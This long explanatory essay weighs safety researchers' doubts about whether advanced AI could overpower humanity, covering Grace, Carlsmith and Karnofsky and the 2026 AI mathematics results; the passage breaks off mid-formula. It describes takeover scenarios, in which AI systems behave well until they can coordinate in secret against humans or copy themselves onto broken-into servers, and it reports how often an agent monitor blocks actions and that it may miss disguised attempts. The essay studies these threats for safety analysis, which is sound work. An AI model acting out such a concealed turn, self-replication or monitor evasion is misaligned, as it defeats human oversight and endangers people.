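# Whether advanced AI could overpower humanity as a whole: the doubts raised by safety researchers

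## The claim that advanced AI could overpower humanity, and who has doubted it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of what humanity could otherwise achieve. One common argument for taking the risk seriously concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. Misaligned AI could cause such a catastrophe only if it were powerful enough to defeat or displace humanity. Arguments for AI risk have often assumed that any AI more intelligent than people would be that powerful. Between 2018 and 2022, several researchers who took the risk seriously questioned that assumption.

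Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, laid the argument out in three steps before listing the gaps she saw in it. Grace, a researcher at the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, drew the outline from her reading and from many conversations with people who work on AI risk. In slightly shortened form it runs:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system will probably be goal-directed.
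2. If they build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems would be able to take control of it from humans.

The case for the first step is partly economic. Companies have reason to build systems that pursue objectives by themselves, because such systems save their owners the work of planning. Training might also produce such systems unintentionally. For the second step, Grace gives the example of an AI whose only objective is to maximize a company's revenue. It could serve the company well for a time, then gather enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that wreck society. Such goals are easy to find and useful for a while, but nobody knows how to reliably give a powerful system a specific goal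 that is safe.

Grace raises objections to all three steps. Only the third concerns relative strength, so a person can accept that AI systems will have goals and that those goals will be bad, but still doubt that the systems would win. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* considers all three steps likely and says that a change of mind about any one of them would change the overall assessment of the risk.

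### Two versions of the third step

The third step has a rapid version and a gradual version, and the argument works if either one holds. In the rapid version, superhuman AI destroys humanity quickly through extreme skill at designing technology and at scheming. It might already have that skill, or it might first acquire it in an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which AI repeatedly improves itself. Grace adds that the AI may not need to be enormously clever, since minds only slightly smarter than humans could come up with highly destructive ideas. In the gradual version, AI systems accumulate power and resources more easily than people do because they are more intelligent, and they eventually control the future.

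These versions require different things. To destroy humanity quickly, an AI needs either a very large lead or a means of destruction that takes very few resources, and it must succeed before people organize a response. A fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, would help it by leaving people little time to react. To gain control gradually, AI systems need only a modest advantage, but the advantage has to last, and the systems have to keep what they gain. Showing that a slightly superhuman AI could not defeat a modern state within a year would therefore count heavily against the rapid version but hardly at all against the gradual one.

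Both versions describe a takeover, in which AI systems act to seize control from humans. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, humans lose influence step by step because AI replaces them in their work and institutions, without any AI having to seize control.

### Smarter than any person, stronger than all people

Grace uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable individual human. But the opponent in the third step is humanity as a whole, with people acting through firms, states, armies and science, and using their accumulated knowledge, equipment and own AI tools. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith wrote that an AI that far outperformed the best individual workers would not necessarily outperform the best human collectives using the best available technology, which might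 include AI that does what its users want.

The gap between the best individual and humanity as a whole depends on the task. Carlsmith notes that organizations have a particular advantage over individuals on work that many people can do in parallel. Some work can't be divided that way. Grace imagines a scale of mathematical problems on which several people can solve problems of level nine and nobody can solve one of level ten. Humanity as a whole then can't solve a level-ten problem either, so the first AI to do so surpasses the best human mathematician and all of human society at once. It is hard to know which kind of task would decide a struggle for control. Manufacturing weapons and fighting wars take large numbers of people and machines, but a single scientific insight could also matter a great deal.

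The step from "smarter than any person" to "stronger than all people" seemed natural partly because of an analogy with other species. According to this argument, humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so humans should expect to lose their own position to something more intelligent than they are. Carlsmith regards this as "suggestive, but far from airtight", but he accepts the broader worry that intelligent agents are a powerful force for changing the world and that building ones much more intelligent than people is playing with fire.

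### Decisive strategic advantage and superintelligence

Much of the vocabulary in this debate, including the term "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition of the term, "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination", but adopts a narrower one. Under that definition, an agent has a decisive strategic advantage if it has effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. This is very hard to meet, since an AI that had beaten every army would still fall short if it had no answer to, say, a coordinated shutdown of the power grid.

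The advantage also depends on circumstances. According to the *Decisive strategic advantage* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Whether an AI has the advantage therefore depends on its opponents' defences and AI, which can improve, as well as on its own abilities. The entry also notes that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction. An AI could destroy civilization and itself in the same attack without ever dominating the world. Partly for this reason, Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a lower bar, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society.

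*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, reconstructs his reasoning as a chain of propositions. In this reconstruction, machine intelligence is easy enough to improve that a system undergoes an intelligence explosion, the explosion probably gives that system a decisive strategic advantage, and a system with that advantage determines the fate of the world. This puts a single system in charge, whereas Grace's third step refers to a set of AI systems, and Carlsmith explicitly drops the requirement of a single winner. He is concerned with whether humans lose power for good, to one system or to many competing ones. He observes that no single person or institution rules the world today, and chimpanzees are still powerless beside humans.

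Bostrom's word "superintelligence" sets a higher standard than Grace's "superhuman". In the definition that the EA Forum gives, a superintelligence vastly exceeds any human across all relevant domains. Bostrom distinguished three forms:

- A speed superintelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* entry, can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. This wording comes from the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry.
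- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, as the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry has it.

The argument that AI could think faster than people starts from hardware. Carlsmith repeats Bostrom's comparison between neurons, which fire at most some hundreds of times a second, and modern computers, which can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. This ratio between components does not show that a machine would think ten million times faster than a person, since a machine might need many more operations to reach the same conclusion.

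Collective superintelligence is most relevant to the third step. If a large firm or a scientific community counts as a cognitive system, then a collective superintelligence by definition far outperforms organizations as well as individuals. Superhuman AI in Grace's sense need not outperform organizations. Much of the disagreement about whether "advanced AI" could overpower humanity may arise because one side pictures a system slightly better than the best scientist and the other pictures something closer to a civilization. Measuring cognitive labour, the total amount of thinking work that people or machines do, would help to distinguish the two.

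### The doubters and what they accept

None of the five main doubters in this debate thinks that AI will stay weak. Grace thinks that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation, and she doubts that a small number of somewhat superhuman systems could quickly take over. Yet her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's information and at coordinating with one another. She also guesses that there is a lot of headroom between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. She concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but she does not see how one would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. She describes her objections as gaps that somebody may be able to fill, or may already have filled in work she had not read.

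The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, compare humans using AI that has only short-term goals with an AI that makes its own plans over years. A short-term goal might be to design a bridge or write a program to a specification. Barak and Edelman doubt that the long-term planner would have a large advantage. Their distinction between short-term and long-term AI resembles the more familiar one between tool AI, which carries out bounded tasks for a user and has no long-term aims of its own, and agentic AI, which plans and acts over many steps towards a goal. The two distinctions do not quite match, because they count some agents, such as systems that drive cars or execute trades, as short-term AI.

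They expect AI to surpass current human performance in many fields within a few decades, including software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of scientific discovery. For the sake of argument, they also accept that a single system could far outperform all humans across many fields, and that an AI with long-term goals might exist. They consider people's use of AI for war and manipulation a real danger, but outside the scope of their argument.

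Eric Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Carlsmith cites his distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers" to support the point that the success of a bid for power depends on the opposition as well as on what the AI can do. Under this distinction, an AI could have extraordinary capabilities without thereby having power over everyone else.

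Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examined the standard arguments in a 2018 talk titled *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* and later in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Carlsmith reports that Garfinkel, among others, suggested that the arguments for existential risk from AI had shifted over time. Garfinkel does not dispute that machines could become more intelligent than people. In 2017 he and several colleagues published *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody of arguments that machines could never do so.

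### What rests on the third step

Carlsmith's report allows a rough estimate of how much the third step matters. He breaks the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six are true. The AI systems in question outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would involve.

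| Premise | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Strong incentives exist to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
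| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is about 5%. Carlsmith gives 40% to the fifth premise, the one closest to Grace's third step. He reasons that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from the end of human control, and that people might well contain the problem, especially if AI improves slowly. But he also thinks a world in which AI systems have already done that much damage while seeking power is in serious trouble.

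If a reader finds the doubters persuasive and halves the 40% to 20%, the total falls to about 2.6%. If a reader is certain that the power-seeking would end in disempowerment, the total rises only to about 12.8%, because the other premises can still fail. The total is proportional to the probability of each premise, so halving any other one would also halve the total, and these calculations don't show that the fifth premise is the weakest.

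A doubter may have reason to lower the fourth probability as well as the fifth. If organized humans with good tools tend to catch power-seeking AI early, fewer incidents will reach a trillion dollars of damage. Halving both probabilities leaves an overall estimate of about 1.3%. This risks counting the same doubt twice, because the fifth probability applies only to worlds where those early defences have already failed, and human institutions in those worlds may be weaker than the doubters suppose.

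Carlsmith warns against relying on the exact figures. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, a range that includes both 5.1% and 2.6%. He also worried that splitting the argument into many premises makes the estimate too low, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. As a partial check, he recast the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again reached about 5%. The last premise covers everything from the deployment of misaligned systems to the catastrophe itself, and halving its probability lowers the overall estimate to about 2.3%.

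A reader who gave the fifth premise a probability of zero would still not have ruled out an AI catastrophe. Carlsmith's overall estimate excludes cases in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, and cases in which misaligned AI does irreparable harm without seeking power.

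## Whether human power comes from individual intelligence

Grace's third step sets AI against humanity, so it matters where humanity's power comes from. If it comes mainly from individual intelligence, a machine more intelligent than any person already has the main source of that power. Grace attributes human power to shared knowledge and cooperation instead.

She illustrates this with Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, a person of average intelligence in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Much of what Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than from his own. Bob's society also coordinates far better. It has banks and instant messaging, while the most coordination Alice sees might be an occasional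 meeting of several tribes.

On this view, an AI only as intelligent as a person, without access to what society has built up, would achieve about as much as Alice. An AI twice as intelligent as any human would earn a larger share of the technology that anyone can buy, but its technology would not be twice as good, because a single mind adds almost nothing to the technology that exists.

Barak and Edelman make the same point with Newton and Archimedes. They argue that Newton achieved more because he lived later and had more earlier work to build on, not necessarily because he was smarter. They roughly estimate that the scientific revolution led to a 10,000-fold increase in economic output and a trillion-fold increase in the distances people can measure in space, even though people still had the same brains as hunter-gatherers.

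Grace's main example of the gap between one mind and a society is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, a mathematician of legendary ability, among them. She writes that anyone who expects an entity somewhat smarter than a person to make even better weapons by itself is therefore off by a factor of about a hundred thousand. That number is too large as a measure of thinking alone, because most of the workforce built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Only a few thousand people worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. To replace the laboratory, an AI would have had to match only those few thousand people, but it would still have needed the plants.

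### Cumulative culture

Anthropologists call this build-up of knowledge cumulative culture. Each generation learns what earlier ones worked out, improves some of it and passes it on, until people routinely use techniques that none of them could have invented alone. Grace refers to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) as the standard work on this, though she says she has not read it. The book supports her view with cases such as the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that was a staple of the local Aboriginal people, but did not follow all the steps the local people used to make it safe. Both men died, although the local people lived well in the same area.

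Experiments comparing children with other primates also suggest that human abilities come partly from learning from one another. Esther Herrmann and colleagues, in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but much better on tests of communication and learning from others. Lewis Dean and colleagues, in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each with a better reward than the last. After thirty hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half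 hours. The children taught and copied one another, and those who did so more got further.

These experiments also complicate Grace's claim, because teaching and imitation are mental abilities. Chimpanzees lack human culture partly because their brains are different. So a difference between individual minds made cumulative culture possible, even if culture then produced most of human power. An AI that was much better than people at learning from others could gain a great deal from that ability alone, however well it reasoned on its own.

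### When passing the best person means passing everyone

Suppose *n* people work on a task and their individual contributions are *x*₁, *x*₂, ..., *x*ₙ. The group achieves the sum of these contributions in an additive task, where many people can share the work, but only the largest of them in a best-attempt task, where they cannot divide it.

Suppose a million people contribute an average of 1 unit each, the best of them contributes 5, and an AI contributes 10. If the contributions add up, the people produce a million units and the AI produces 10. Matching them would take 100,000 copies of the AI, so the outcome depends on how many copies can run at once. If only the best attempt counts, the people score 5 and the AI scores 10, so one copy is enough to outperform them all.

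The level-ten mathematical problem in Grace's footnote is a best-attempt task. But surpassing the best individual at such a task may mean surpassing society less often than it seems, because a large group gets many attempts. Suppose each of 1,000 mathematicians has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the idea that solves a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An AI with a 10% chance per attempt is a hundred times as likely to succeed as any one mathematician, but a single attempt gives it a much lower chance than the group. With ten independent attempts, its chance rises to 65%, about the same as the group's. An AI that surpasses the best individual therefore surpasses society only on problems that people have almost no chance of solving, however many of them try.

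### One player against many

Chess and Go are close to best-attempt tasks, since a side plays one move at a time and gains nothing from good moves it considered and rejected. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, played a game over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team voted on each move, with a day to decide and suggestions from four young advisers. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

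A crowd of that size could not beat Kasparov, the best individual player, but by discussing and voting it gave him an extremely hard game. Playing alone, almost any of its members would have lost to him quickly. The game was not a clean test of human minds, because voters could consult chess programs and Kasparov could read their plans on a public forum.

In May 2017, AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google-owned DeepMind, played five leading Chinese professionals who consulted one another on their moves. The professionals resigned, even though they drew on centuries of human study of the game as well as their own abilities.

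AlphaGo had also learned from human games at first. Later that year DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which used none. After three days of playing against itself, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In Go, a machine rebuilt and surpassed the accumulated knowledge of human players without using any of it, which an isolated genius like Alice could never have done. Go suits this method unusually well because a program can easily play millions of games and the rules settle who has won. Nobody can practise governing a country or fighting a war that way.

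### Mathematical problems that no human had solved

Mathematics also has an exact test of success, but all human effort has so far failed to solve its open problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how regularly prime numbers occur.

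The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs had checked the proof. These checks leave very little doubt that it is correct.

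Other results had led up to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* starts the sequence in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October the company released 706 results at once. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still described answers to Erdős's problems as AI's greatest successes in mathematics, so AI might have been solving only the kind of problem that suited it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain this way. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), points out that people had named such a proof in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

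This appears to be the case in Grace's footnote, since mathematicians had failed at the problem for 167 years, but a human took part. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge guided the work for months. Alpöge himself gives the machine more credit: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Many mathematicians, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, see the result as "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries neither could make alone. On that reading, one expert with an AI outdid the rest of humanity, which is a weaker result than an AI doing so alone.

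Humanity may also have been closer to a proof than it seemed. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a separate draft of more than 900 pages without AI assistance. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. If it can be repaired, humans were capable of proving the hypothesis without AI.

The size of the Lean proof suggests that the quantity of work mattered as well as its quality. According to Understanding AI, the proof is probably longer than all the Lean code that humans have ever written. A month before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao said that mathematics was moving from an age of lone heroes to an industrial age of large-scale work (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett 2026). If he is right, mathematics is becoming more of an additive task, and AI's advantage there comes partly from how much labour it can supply.

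Mathematicians do not yet know what ideas the Riemann proof contains. Human experts have unpacked an OpenAI model's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the quasi-Riemann proof uses many things people had toyed with but had not put together. At first glance, the Riemann proof seems to him to have completely different ingredients. His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell how much of the Riemann proof is new theory and how much is existing technique. If the AI mostly combined known ideas, then Grace is right that the power lay in shared knowledge, but one system used that knowledge better than the community that built it.

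Grace also expected moderately superhuman AI to add its discoveries to shared knowledge. The Riemann proof has done so only in part. Anyone can now rely on the theorem, but Tao said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it (quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*). De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can share and understand. A result that people cannot follow may be worth more to those who have the AI that produced it than to everyone else.

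It is uncertain how far the evidence from mathematics applies to a struggle for control. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the necessary kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so that a system could solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### What past progress can show about higher intelligence

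Even if human power comes from shared knowledge, AI can draw on that knowledge too. Language models learn from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Grace's best guess already accounts for this, but she adds that some knowledge is never written down. People copy one another's habits, learn from colleagues, and inherit objects that embody other people's thinking. A factory owner benefits from the work of the engineers who designed the factory, even if the owner could not explain how it runs. She thinks AI systems could probably use these sources too, if people gave them the same opportunities.

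Another reply to Barak and Edelman's history is that, if human brains stayed the same throughout, it cannot show what better brains would have achieved. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's progress equals intelligence multiplied by the stock of knowledge, and that intelligence stays at 1 while the stock grows from 1 to 10,000. Knowledge would account for all of the growth in progress, but raising intelligence to 2 would still have doubled each year's progress. The real relationship is unknown, and extra intelligence might add much less.

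Barak and Edelman also argue from the theory of computing. A simple machine that passes a certain threshold becomes universal, meaning that with enough memory and time it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Even a grid of very simple cells can do this if the grid is large enough. Past the threshold, the system is limited by its total resources rather than by the simplicity of each cell. They suggest that humans passed a similar threshold, and that language, printing and the internet then let them combine their minds. But universality doesn't guarantee speed. A grid of simple cells may need vastly more steps than a well-designed processor to finish the same calculation, and in a conflict the slower side may not have enough time to finish.

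The events of 2026 come closer to the comparison that history lacks, because human mathematicians' knowledge changed little in a year while AI changed a great deal. Hundreds of old problems were solved within a few months. At least in mathematics, this is evidence against Barak and Edelman's claim that individual intelligence has not been the bottleneck since language developed. Some of these results may be due to the amount of machine labour rather than to higher intelligence.

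### Rights, roles and money

People get power from society as well as knowledge. Grace points out that a person's power varies enormously depending on whether they have a job, an income, citizenship or high office, and whether anyone listens to them. Humans may choose to give AI systems none of these. A system without legal rights would be at a disadvantage in trade and politics, however much it knew.

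Grace also expects the intellectual work of AI systems to be sold, much as a household today sells its labour instead of trying to build up its own store of technology. Human workers gain some power through their wages. AI systems would probably receive no wages, since they do not need them as motivation, and the proceeds would go to their owners. Grace allows, however, that a system that writes advertisements could word them to slightly further its own goals while still giving the client what it asked for.

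So far, people have received the recognition, as Grace describes. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof, they congratulated Alpöge. But an AI agent that cannot spend money, log in to accounts or run programs is less useful, so competing companies have reason to grant it these things, whether or not it has legal rights. An AI may also be able to act through a person who has the rights it lacks. Grace's barrier therefore depends on people noticing how AI systems use their access and being able to take it back. She offers it as a reason to doubt a rapid takeover, and says that more powerful systems might still take power in the long run if nothing else changes.

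### Why corporations have not taken over

Grace argues that the case for AI catastrophe proves too much, because the same reasoning would apply to corporations. She rewrites its three steps with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals that do not fully match humanity's, and they can do things far beyond the ability of any individual. They have more labour, knowledge and money than any one person, and many legal rights. The argument would then imply that corporations will take control of the future from humans. Corporations do seek power and cause serious problems, but few people consider them a threat to human existence.

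Grace anticipates some replies, such as that corporations are made of humans who can rein them in, or that they are not smart or coherent enough. She says that if these replies are right, anyone making the original argument has to mention these properties and show that AI differs in them.

Defenders of the argument answer that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because it contains only a small part of humanity. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million workers, or roughly one person in every 4,000. A corporation might become dangerous if its members coordinated extremely well, but employees only partly share their employer's aims, and large organizations lose a lot of effort to poor coordination. AI, by contrast, can grow by running on more computers, without recruiting anyone, and copies of one system might coordinate more easily.

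The East India Company, a British trading company, comes closest to being a historical exception. It raised a private army of about 260,000 men and ruled much of India. Its rule ended in 1858, after many of its Indian soldiers had rebelled. An organization staffed by copies of a single AI might not face that danger.

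## How many AI workers there would be, and how fast they would improve

Grace grants that many AI systems together could achieve what a single one could not, and developers can add copies by using more computers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) argued on these grounds that AI no smarter than people could still defeat all of humanity.

Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He asks the reader to assume that the systems coordinate against humans, and argues only about whether they would succeed. Bostrom and others had based their arguments on AI with abilities far beyond the human range. Karnofsky instead pictures a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as people on Earth, who try to bring down civilization using only the internet.

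### Counting the copies

Karnofsky's estimate compares the computing needed to create an AI system with the computing needed to run it. He adapts both figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts AI progress partly by comparing computers with brains. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ FLOP, and that one copy then uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the developer spends as much computing on running copies as it spent on training,

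number of copies = training compute ÷ (compute per copy per second × running time in seconds).

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the result is about 317 million copies running for one year. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at 5 billion. Changing any one input tenfold changes the result tenfold:

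| Inputs | Copies |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's figures | 317 million |
| Training takes 10³¹ FLOP | 3.2 billion |
| Training takes 10²⁹ FLOP | 32 million |
| A copy uses 10¹³ FLOP per second | 3.2 billion |
| A copy uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 32 million |
| Copies run for five weeks | about 3.2 billion |
| Copies run for ten years | 32 million |

Some of these changes are quite plausible. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate, so using the central estimate would leave 32 million copies. He also assumes about ten times as much computing for training as the report expected to be available in 2036, when his scenario is set. Adjusting both figures leaves about 3 million copies, although a system trained with so little computing might not reach human level.

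The inputs also tend to move together. Suppose human-level ability needs a model ten times as large, and the developer increases the training data in proportion, as is common practice. Training then takes about a hundred times as much computing and running a copy takes ten times as much, so the developer can run ten times as many copies. This is why Karnofsky says a later arrival date would only raise his numbers. A more recent trend lowers them, because since 2024 developers have obtained better answers by letting models work longer on each problem, which increases the computing needed to run a worker of any given ability.

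A yearly budget also understates what the hardware can do, because the machines can still be used after the year ends. If training took a full year, the same machines could run 317 million copies indefinitely. If it took a hundred days, the machines must be faster, and they could run about 1.2 billion copies at once. Because the copies would not need sleep, 317 million of them working at human speed would put in as many hours as about 1.4 billion full-time employees, who each work roughly 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

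Karnofsky expects the initial number of AI copies to grow. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, until they numbered in the billions. He doesn't think restricting AI to a small share of the world's computers would remove the danger, because a single system that broke into enough servers could begin copying itself there.

### Who pays for the copies and who manages them

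At 2021 prices, when one dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost $10 trillion. An early critique of Karnofsky's scenario stated that this was much more than the world's net wealth, which it put at $100 trillion. A reader pointed out that $10 trillion is only a tenth of that. The corrected version compares the cost with a net wealth of $510 trillion and a yearly world output of $100 trillion.

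Computing also gets cheaper. If its price halves every 2.5 to 4 years, the same run would cost between about $160 billion and $740 billion in 2036. Cotra assumed that developers would be willing to spend about $100 billion on a single run by 2040. Karnofsky's scenario is therefore expensive for a company, but a large state could afford it.

The critic therefore expects governments to pay for such a system and to treat a rival's lead as a threat to their existence. Governments might restrict chip exports, steal the technology or even attack the computers. The first developer would probably have human-level AI to itself for only six months to two years. After that, other powers would have their own populations of AI workers, in addition to Karnofsky's 317 million.

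Using so many workers would also be difficult. A manager at a trading firm who suddenly received a million new staff would have to create jobs, teams and a chain of command for them. A million drones watching a city might be easier to direct than a thousand analysts who depend on one another's work. The problem would be smaller if AI systems managed other AI systems, or if firms had years of practice with weaker ones. Scientific research may also divide into separate projects more easily than most office work. But research results still have to go through prototyping, manufacturing, trials and regulatory review before they become products, which takes 10 to 15 years in pharmaceuticals. The developer could borrow against its inventions in the meantime, but if investors saw human-level AI coming, they might already have driven up the price of chips, energy and land.

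Despite these objections, the critic finds an AI takeover plausible and doubts that it would require hundreds of millions of copies.

### How many agents run today

Later estimates are lower. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the computers used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues, a leading company runs 200,000 copies of an expert AI programmer in March 2027. In the scenario, these copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, or about 1.5 million people. These numbers are smaller mainly because the writers expect powerful AI sooner, while training runs are still far below 10³⁰ FLOP.

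Companies rarely publish how many agents they run. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic disclosed having around 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any given time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. That is about one ten-thousandth of the number of copies in Karnofsky's estimate. The count leaves out the agents that Anthropic's customers use, so the company can run many more. But an agent in this count may not match a human researcher, and many may be doing small jobs.

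### The share of cognitive labour that AI spends on its own aims

Grace agrees that quantity matters, but she measures it differently. She thinks AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilizations probably could. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how much of the world's cognitive labour AI performs and how much of that labour serves the AI systems' own goals. Some of that labour will not be directed at goals at all, most of the rest may go to work people assigned, and only part of what remains would go to seizing power.

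In Karnofsky's figures, 317 million AI copies work alongside 5 billion people. If each copy does as much as one person, AI performs about 6% of all cognitive labour. Karnofsky assumes that every copy is working against humanity, which makes the whole 6% hostile. If the copies instead spend only 1% of their effort on their own aims, the hostile share falls to 0.06%. That still equals the work of about 3 million people, but billions of people and the remaining 99% of the AI effort would be doing other work, including security.

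Grace expects AI to do most of the world's cognitive labour eventually if people keep building hardware. If it first did only a small part for several decades, that would probably prevent a sudden catastrophe, and people would gain long experience of dealing with AI systems that try to gain power.

Her calculation treats hostile effort as a fairly steady share of AI labour, diverted from ordinary work. Karnofsky expects something more like a revolution, in which AI systems behave well while their numbers grow, then turn on humans together once they have a real chance. The hostile share could then be close to zero for years and rise to nearly all AI labour within days, so a low share measured during the quiet period would be little evidence of safety. Such a shift is more likely if the systems share goals and can coordinate in secret.

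Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of today's share. Raj reports that the company examined more than a billion decisions its agents made in August 2026, and that its online monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. The system also flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of the most serious to humans. A blocked action may be a mistake, and the monitor may miss a well-disguised attempt, so the true share could be lower or higher. The figures fit Grace's picture of a small leak, but they would look about the same if the systems were waiting to act.

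### When a feedback loop speeds up

The number of AI workers and their quality would both rise faster if the workers improved AI itself. Many arguments for a rapid takeover rely on such a feedback loop. Grace replies that feedback loops can run at any speed, and that technology already helps people improve technology without causing explosive progress.

Grace also questions a second argument for rapid growth, which is that because a small change in the brain made humans far more capable than chimpanzees, AI that moves slightly past human level might leap far ahead. She answers that the change may have mattered mainly because it helped people communicate. Even if evolution did produce a powerful cognitive trick at that point, AI researchers would not necessarily discover the same trick just as their systems reach human level.

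Economists have worked out when a feedback loop accelerates. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the training compute. In a simple version of their model,

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(*E* − 1),

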